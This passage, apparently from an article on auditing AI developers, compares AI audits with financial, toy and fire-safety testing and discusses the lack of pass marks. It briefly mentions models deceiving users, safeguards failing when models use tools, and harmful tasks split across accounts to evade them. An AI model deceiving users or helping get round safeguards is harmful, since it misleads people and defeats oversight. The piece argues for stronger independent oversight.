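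Good records would help an auditor who arrives after the change. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An accountant can trace past payments through a ledger, but an AI auditor could trace safety decisions only if the developer had to log them as it made them.

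General-purpose models also have no fixed use. A toy laboratory knows that children chew toys, so it tests for lead. A model may answer homework questions, write software or run other programs for hours, and a safeguard that works in a short chat may fail when the model can use tools. People can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. British fire testing dealt with a smaller version of this problem by approving only the exact combination of materials tested. Developers and their customers combine models and tools in far too many ways to test each one, so an auditor has to examine both how the model performs in tests and how well the company monitors use and responds to trouble.

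For an accreditor, the hardest difference between testing AI models and testing other products is that AI models have no pass marks. Toy laboratories and boiler inspectors can test against a numerical limit, but there is no comparable limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, or how often it may deceive its user. Brundage and colleagues note that most existing laws require developers to have safety policies but specify little about what those policies must achieve. Auditors can therefore often measure a company only against its own promises.

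Financial auditors also rely on judgement, but they have detailed accounting rules to apply. Koivula and Tlaie propose writing standards for methods and evidence first, then basing formal accreditation on them. Auditors are due at six companies within weeks, so the contracts those companies sign are likely to settle many of these questions before any standards body does.
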